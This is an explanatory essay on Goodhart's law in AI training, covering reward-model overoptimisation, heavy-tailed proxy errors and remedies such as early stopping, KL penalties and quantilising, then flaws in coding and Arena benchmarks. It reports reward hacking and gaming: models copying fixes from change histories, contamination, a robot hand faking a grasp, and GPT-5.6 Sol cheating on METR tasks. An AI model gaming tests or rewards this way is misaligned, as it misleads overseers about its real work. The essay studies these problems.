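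- Regressional: choosing a high score also means choosing a large error in the score. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will find that the tallest are not as good as their height suggests, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: extreme scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship doesn't hold. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
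- Causal: acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest slows the wind there.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

These effects often occur together. Baker's ice-cream shop, whose manager could attract customers by giving away ice cream, is a causal case, and the Texarkana contractors who taught pupils the test answers are an adversarial one. Only the regressional effect is unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

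### Why the top score is too high

The size of the regressional effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true worth plus an independent error:

M = G + E

Suppose also that G and E both follow the standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since worth and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so a candidate that scores m is worth m/2 on average. If the error has a different variance, the general rule is

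average worth at score m = m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(E)]

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. The candidate with that score is worth only about 2.3 on average.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average worth of the top scorer | Average worth of the best candidate |
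|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The top score overstates the chosen candidate's true value, and the gap grows as more candidates are searched. The decision loss also grows, from about 0.7 with 100 candidates to 1.4 with a million. But the chosen candidate keeps getting better, and even a search through only ten does much better than a random pick, which is worth 0 on average. If this were the only mechanism, the only reason to stop searching would be the time and computation it takes.

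*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest of the four to beat, because a Bayesian correction can remove the exaggeration. Here the correction halves every score, which gives the right expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't reduce the decision loss. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more accurate than others. Suppose a rough test (error variance 1) gives one candidate 4.6, and a precise test (error variance 0.1) gives another 3. The first candidate is worth about 2.3 on average and the second 3/1.1 ≈ 2.7, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

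### When harder selection stops helping

Normally distributed errors do limited harm because very large ones are extremely rare. Suppose instead that a proxy matches the goal exactly for almost every candidate, but one in 10,000 triggers a glitch, unrelated to the candidate's worth, that adds a random 100 to 1,000 points.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the glitch | Average worth of the top scorer | Same, with normal errors and no glitch |
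|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | About 0 | 3.1 |

The proxy with the glitch is the better of the two for small searches. With 100,000 candidates it is useless, because about ten have the glitch and the winner is usually the one that got the most extra points. An analyst who tested the proxy on 1,000 candidates beforehand would have had a 90 percent chance of finding no errors.

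Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of the goal and the goal has no upper limit. If the error's tail is light enough, the average worth of options scoring above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average worth eventually returns to that of options chosen at random, a result they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

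When the errors in a proxy have a light-tailed distribution, a very high score most likely comes from high worth combined with a fairly large error, whereas with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from ordinary worth combined with one enormous error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also calculate how selecting on the proxy affects the goal itself when the goal lies between 0 and 1. If the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution, which is the borderline case, the average true value of the selected options rises to a plateau as selection tightens. If the error follows a power law, a kind of heavy tail, the average rises and then falls back to where it started. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. Hard selection works very well when a few options are enormously better than the rest, as long as errors of that size are rarer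 still.

In all of these cases the decision-maker does at least as well as random choice, but they can do worse when the size of the error depends on the option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the worst options have the heaviest error tails. Selecting harder on the proxy then lowers the average worth of the chosen options without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of worth.

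El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less contrived case, in which a system recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The best version scores 56,539 on the goal, but the version that scores highest on the measure reaches only 986 on the goal, less than 2 percent as much. The simulation is very simple, and they don't claim that real recommendation systems behave this way.

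Heavy tails matter in practice only if the search is large enough to reach them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates on artificial data. With normal errors, selecting from more candidates was never harmful. With errors from a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, it was harmful at all six levels of correlation when the tails were heaviest (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). The results were borderline at 10 degrees of freedom, and at 30 degrees of freedom, more candidates always helped. A t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is still technically heavy-tailed, but 512 candidates are too few for that to matter.

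A higher correlation between proxy and goal made the downturn later and smaller but did not prevent it. In tests where the size of the error varied between candidates, best-of-n did worse than random selection in the case with the largest downturn. One proxy that failed had a rank accuracy of 0.828, which would look respectable in most reports on reward model quality.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

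Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 strings from a language model. They also ran a search program that altered text bit by bit to raise Starling's score. Most of the scores followed something close to a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. The search found some higher scores, but only for text that a language model would almost never write.

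This is reassuring about glitches like those in the table, though a search can't cover every possible string. But experiments with reward models had already found that harder optimisation eventually does harm, whereas it should keep helping if errors have light tails and are independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the quality of the answer.

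One of their examples shows that this is enough. Suppose worth follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores options exactly if they are worth more than 1 or less than −1, and scores the mediocre ones in between with a normal error of standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of worth. Yet about one option in 800 is mediocre and scores above 6, while only about one in a billion is worth more than 6. Almost every very high score therefore belongs to a mediocre option.

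Something similar could happen if a reward model judged ordinary good answers accurately but strange ones erratically. Checking that its errors average to zero would not reveal the problem.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how performance on the real objective changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. This would normally take a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

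They measured how far optimisation had moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original model does. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers used its square root, d. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

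gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score is zero for the original model, rises at first, reaches its peak at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| About 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

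The decline is slow because d grows with the square root of the logarithm of n. Generating seven times the ideal number of answers reduces the gain by only 5 percent.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), and required a much larger KL divergence to get similar results. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the optimisation pressure of different methods.

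Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller ones.

Gao and colleagues attributed part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores to the regressional effect, and the downturn mainly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length, and optimisation will produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

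The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model and real people, or between what people choose and what they want, so the true curve for a system trained on human judgements could peak earlier.

### Larger models and newer methods

Later work has confirmed the general pattern. Some developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The comparisons are still a proxy, because they are a limited sample of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that DPO and related methods also get worse at high KL divergence.

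Gao's team never found a neat rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, a developer has M comparisons and keeps KL divergence to at most K. The largest possible gain is then roughly

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true worth and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of K and ln(pM) sets the limit, so moving further from the original model is pointless once K exceeds what the data can support.

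The rule was tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results and did better than the alternatives tested.

If the rule holds generally, more data increases the gain only slowly. The gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, so doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The rule also suggests a rough limit for best-of-n. Since K is then about ln n − 1, choosing among many more answers than there are relevant comparisons in the training data has little benefit. However, the formula gives a ceiling on the gain. A poor proxy can do much worse, and the formula doesn't predict how much performance on the real goal falls when a developer optimises the proxy too far.

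A proxy that ranks the best answer first can also cause trouble in reinforcement learning. It leads to no decision loss in best-of-n, where the developer compares all the answers at once, but reinforcement learning shifts the model's behaviour gradually towards answers that score better than its current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad answer scores above that average but below the best answer, training can stall near the bad answer. A test of whether the proxy ranks the best answer first would not detect this.

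### Leaving something out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a proxy omits something people care about. Their result, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, is that under certain conditions optimisation leads to unlimited loss, whatever method the optimiser uses.

In an invented example of how the loss arises, an AI system has 12 hours of staff time a day to divide among packing, delivery and safety checks. The goal is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each, so it falls steeply as the time spent on any activity approaches zero. The proxy leaves out safety checks. At first, four of the hours are idle.

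| Hours of packing | Hours of delivery | Hours of safety checks | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.999 | 5.999 | 0.002 | 3.58 | −2.63 |

The proxy and the goal rise together while idle hours remain. After that, more packing and delivery mean fewer safety checks. The proxy can never exceed 3.58, but the goal falls without limit as the system pursues the last tiny gains in the proxy.

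This result follows from three assumptions: the activities compete for a limited resource, the omitted activity can fall to a level where the loss is enormous, and the system keeps optimising until nothing is left to take. The goal would never fall below about 3.41 if the law required one hour of safety checks a day, and there would be no loss if safety checks used different staff.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

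In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe however hard anyone optimises them. They called a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the goal. As Aouad and colleagues describe the result, the condition for an unhackable proxy is very restrictive. Apart from trivial cases, such as a proxy that gives everything the same score, it must rank every possible policy exactly as the goal does. (A policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves.)

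This is much stricter than it sounds, because a policy can involve chance. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy scores of 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks all three correctly. Now add a policy that follows C with 60 percent probability and A otherwise, so its true value and proxy score are both 1.2. Switching from this policy to B raises the proxy score to 1.5 but lowers the true value to 1, so the proxy is hackable.

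The proxy would avoid every such case only if it got the relative sizes of the gaps right as well as the order. In this example, B would need a score of 1, though all the scores could then be multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Such a proxy contains everything the decision-maker needs to know about the goal, and few people who need a proxy have one that good.

### How seriously to take the worst case

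Both theorems prove only that harm is possible, and it may still be unlikely or small. In the example with A, B and C, the most harmful single switch from the mixture loses 0.2, and someone who maximises the proxy chooses C, which is also best by the goal. A hackable proxy may be adequate for the decision at hand. Almost every proxy in ordinary use, including the good ones, is hackable by this definition.

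*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should still treat the severe case as the likely default, because the conditions for a mild outcome are narrow and nobody can find the point at which optimisation turns harmful before reaching it. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

The claim about the turning point is too strong as a general rule, since Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the curve well beyond their data. But they could calculate the gold score for every answer, and nobody can measure what people want from a real system that way. They also tested models incapable of deliberate manipulation. Maier and colleagues are right that a curve from past systems is weak evidence about a system that can do something new, just as a news site's layout experiments are weak evidence about misleading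 headlines.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. An agent with limited capabilities, however, can improve on present performance with a much less informative proxy. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". Like the other theorems, it doesn't establish which case applies to a particular system.

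### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before results on the real goal get worse. On the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the timing doesn't have to be precise, because stopping anywhere between d = 1 and d = 3 gives at least three-quarters of the best possible gain. In best-of-n, that range runs from about 6 to 22,000 answers. If results on the real goal can collapse suddenly, as in the last rows of the staffing example, stopping late does far more harm than stopping early.

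Developers can also pause training repeatedly to collect new human judgements on the latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay constant and the distances from each round can be summed. The new judgements correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the language model has begun to give. They do not reduce the regressional effect, and people have to make new comparisons in every round.

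### Staying close to a trusted policy

Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, because they expect the reward model to be most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

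Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000 points. The new model gives this answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers.

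Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids severe failures of this kind for a broad class of rewards. That class includes some heavy-tailed rewards but not those with power-law tails, so the result is consistent with the downturns in *Whether or Where?*.

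Another option is to measure the distance differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, whose traffic simulation appeared earlier, recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy leads to, and not only in the actions it takes in each situation. For distance they favour the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x)

χ² is about 1 for the model that gives the faulty answer once in a thousand times, and a third for picking the better of two answers. This measure correctly ranks the exploit as the larger change.

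A short derivation shows why this distance suits proxies that correlate with the goal. Put both on a scale where they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. The proxy is then r times the goal plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the goal. A new policy can't raise the average of that error by more than χ, the square root of the divergence. So

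gain in the goal ≥ [gain in the proxy − χ√(1 − r²)] / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ = 2, the goal must rise by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. With χ = 4, the lower bound is −0.5, so the goal is no longer guaranteed to rise. Correlation alone is a poor test of a proxy, but it becomes useful when combined with a limit on how far the new policy can move.

All these penalties have drawbacks even when the proxy is good. Under Aouad's formula, a KL limit of 2 restricts the gain to two standard deviations, however much data the developer has. A penalty also preserves the original policy's faults and makes it hard to find excellent answers unlike anything the original model would produce.

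Capping the reward is an easier way to prevent a heavy tail, but the cap can itself distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the program has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Choosing at random from the good options

Jessica Taylor proposed another approach, quantilising, in 2016. The system ranks options from a trusted source by the proxy and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 1 percent, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. *Embedded Agency* gives the intuition that typical outputs avoid extremal failures, while "optimizing too hard" leads away from what is typical.

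In the glitch example, where one candidate in 10,000 is affected, the top 1 percent contains one glitched candidate for every 99 good ones. A random pick from that group is worth about 2.6 on average, however many candidates there are, while the top scorer of 100,000 is worth about 0.

Picking from the top 1 percent makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If that source does $10 of damage per decision on average, the new policy does at most $1,000 on average. This limit holds however badly the proxy ranks the options, but it offers little protection if the trusted source carries a small risk of disaster, since that risk could become 100 times as large.

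If the proxy has no glitch, quantilising gives up considerable value. The best of 100,000 candidates would be worth about 4.4, compared with 2.7 for a random pick from the top 1 percent. Picking from the top 0.1 percent would narrow the gap but allow ten times as much damage.

### Watching for divergence during training

Developers can decide more easily when to stop optimising if they can see the proxy and the goal diverge. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried two ways to measure this divergence while training Qwen3-8B, a language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a bad proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

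Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent before training to 7.2 percent afterwards, because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90 percent to 10.9 percent. The proxy favoured responses longer than the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so responses grew until they reached the limit and left no room for the answer at the end. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but it answered only about 35 questions, too few to show that it had kept its ability.

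One measure is a running correlation between the proxy and the true reward, taken over a window of recent responses. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The correlation should be near 1, and a fall towards 0 is a warning. In this experiment it stayed near 0 and ended at −0.02, while the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7.

The other measure, the "regret gap", compares how much each reward has changed since training began:

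regret gap = (rise in proxy) − α × (rise in true reward)

The constant α (unrelated to Gao's) converts true reward into proxy points, and is based on how true reward and the proxy moved together during the first tenth of training. The gap should stay near zero as long as the two keep rising together, but it ended at about 1.1.

Developers need both the running correlation and the regret gap, because the correlation can stay at 1 while performance gets worse. Suppose that at the start of training every response's score equals its true value. Later, padding raises every score by 3 points and lowers every response's true value by 1 point. Within any short window of later responses, the better ones still score higher, and the correlation is 1. With α = 1, the regret gap is 3 − (−1) = 4.

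The regret gap also has a weakness, because calculating α assumes that the proxy and the true reward move together early in training. If they were unrelated from the start, as seems likely with the legal proxy, α is mostly noise and the size of the gap means little.

Both measures also require the true reward, which Sahoo and Shenk had for every response because the questions came with correct answers. A developer with that much information could usually train on it directly. Where only a person can judge whether a response is good, it is more practical to have people check a random sample. Checking 100 responses in each of twenty windows would take 2,000 checks and give a margin of error of about ±0.2 on each window's correlation when it is near zero. A developer could then distinguish a proxy that tracks the true reward well from a useless one, but might miss a gradual decline.

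The people who check the sample must also be better judges than the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. If the checkers see the same misleading view as the people who trained the reward model, the correlation will stay high and the regret gap near zero.

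## AI benchmark scores as grounds for decisions, 2024–2026

People often decide whether to release, restrict or buy an AI model based on its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. The scores are a proxy for how useful the model will be, or for how much harm it could do.

Researchers have examined programming benchmarks especially closely. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later fixed or added. The model gets the report and the code as it was before that change, and writes a patch to the code. The patch must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the fix and one to check that everything else still works.

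### Tests that reject correct answers

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the slowdown was due to the models or the tests. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82).

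In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a working patch that used another name would fail. Another 18.8 percent had tests for features missing from the description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

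OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found 82 flawed, which is 59.4 percent of the audited problems and about 16 percent of the benchmark. It audited only problems that o3 kept failing, where tests that reject correct answers are most likely to turn up. The true share of flawed problems in the benchmark could be higher than 16 percent, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject correct answers, because o3 usually passed them, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones.

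Even 16 percent is more than the research group Epoch AI had expected. It had estimated the share of flawed problems at 5 to 10 percent, partly because every problem came from a fix that the project's own maintainers had accepted.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports a similar audit of this benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI put through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task before a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers examined each task.

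| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | About 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% | 34% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Someone who compared the published figures of 59.4 percent and 30 percent would think that SWE-bench Verified was the worse benchmark, when SWE-bench Pro has the larger share of known faults. (The comparison is rough, because the later audit screened every task and also looked for tests that were too lenient.)

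### Models that have seen the answers

If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 percent. A model that scores 80.3 percent must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But it may also have had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

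A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI began to suspect this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a feature that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included a reference to the later software version that introduced it.

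OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. Google's model did so for one problem given only the problem's identification number. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

Faulty tests and contamination are worse in combination. Suppose 82 of 500 problems have tests that nobody can pass without inside knowledge. Model A solves 390 of the 418 sound problems and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 78 percent. Model B solves only 370 sound problems but has memorized the answers to 35 faulty ones, so it scores 81 percent. A buyer who relies on the score would choose Model B, even though it is worse at programming.

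OpenAI had a commercial interest in retiring SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. However, OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it was equally critical of the replacement it had recommended.

### Code that passes but that maintainers refuse

Even a perfect set of tests would check only part of what programmers want from a patch. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the rest. To compare the two standards, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours each.

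The model's patches passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to go into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a patch, about a third of the time the original work took. The patches were therefore of some use, though less than one would expect from the pass rate. The sample was small, and both projects have unusually high standards.

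A follow-up by METR (2026) applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, with a better design. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although the projects had already accepted all of them.

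METR treated that 68 percent as the standard for a good patch and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

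Some refusals were about style, but others were for patches that had not fixed the problem or had broken other code. GPT-5 was also substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, a difference the tests could not detect.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

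OpenAI found tests that were too strict and METR found tests that were too lenient, and the same benchmark can contain both. The two organizations seem to disagree, though, about how often the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one. But METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the patch, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a patch that worked. If the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, OpenAI would count that as a fault in the tests and METR would not.

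### The best of 27 entries

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has no answer key that could be wrong. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 11 points wins about 52 percent.

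Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were privately entering many versions of a model and publishing only one, which visitors could not tell from the leaderboard. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their identity, and traced private entries to their developers. Meta had 27 private entries shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10.

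Publishing only the best of many scores raises the published result even if all the entries are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the highest score benefits from that noise.

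By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, and the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean.

This is the same regressional effect that makes the top score too high in any search. But an overestimate shrinks if people keep voting after the choice. A score that is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes will be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more.

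LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 entries with 3,000 votes. Simulations by Singh and colleagues give much higher but inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 entries in one place and about 50 points for 20 entries in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the entries would vary. The objection is fair, and the low estimate is more credible where the entries are nearly identical.

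When the entries differ, some of the gain is real. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a buyer who unknowingly compares the best of 27 versions from one company with the only version from another. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena didn't address this point in its first reply, and that the practice encourages companies to game the leaderboard.

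LMArena says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many versions as the site can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and suspect that few people knew private testing was an option. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

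The researchers also argue that developers benefit from training on the questions visitors ask, and that the largest companies receive most of those questions. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a separate test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena scores. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of data. The experiment makes a gain on the Arena itself likely but can't show its size.

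Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Three scores for one model

Sometimes a model's score depends on how the testers count what it did, even when everyone agrees on what that was. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can run.

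In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same software. Cheating means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World gives the results of counting these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
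| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, partly because its tasks are too short for such a model. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours. At more than 270 hours, Sol appears to be far ahead of both.

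An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 60 percent if the testers leave those five tasks out. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have solved the same share of those tasks honestly as it did of the rest. If it cheats mostly where it can't find an honest solution, 60 percent is too high.

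The best treatment depends on the decision. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it would have no use for the result. A regulator who wants to know the most a model could do should be more cautious, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, although the findings were hardly flattering to OpenAI.)

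Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the tasks and manages what it keeps from earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

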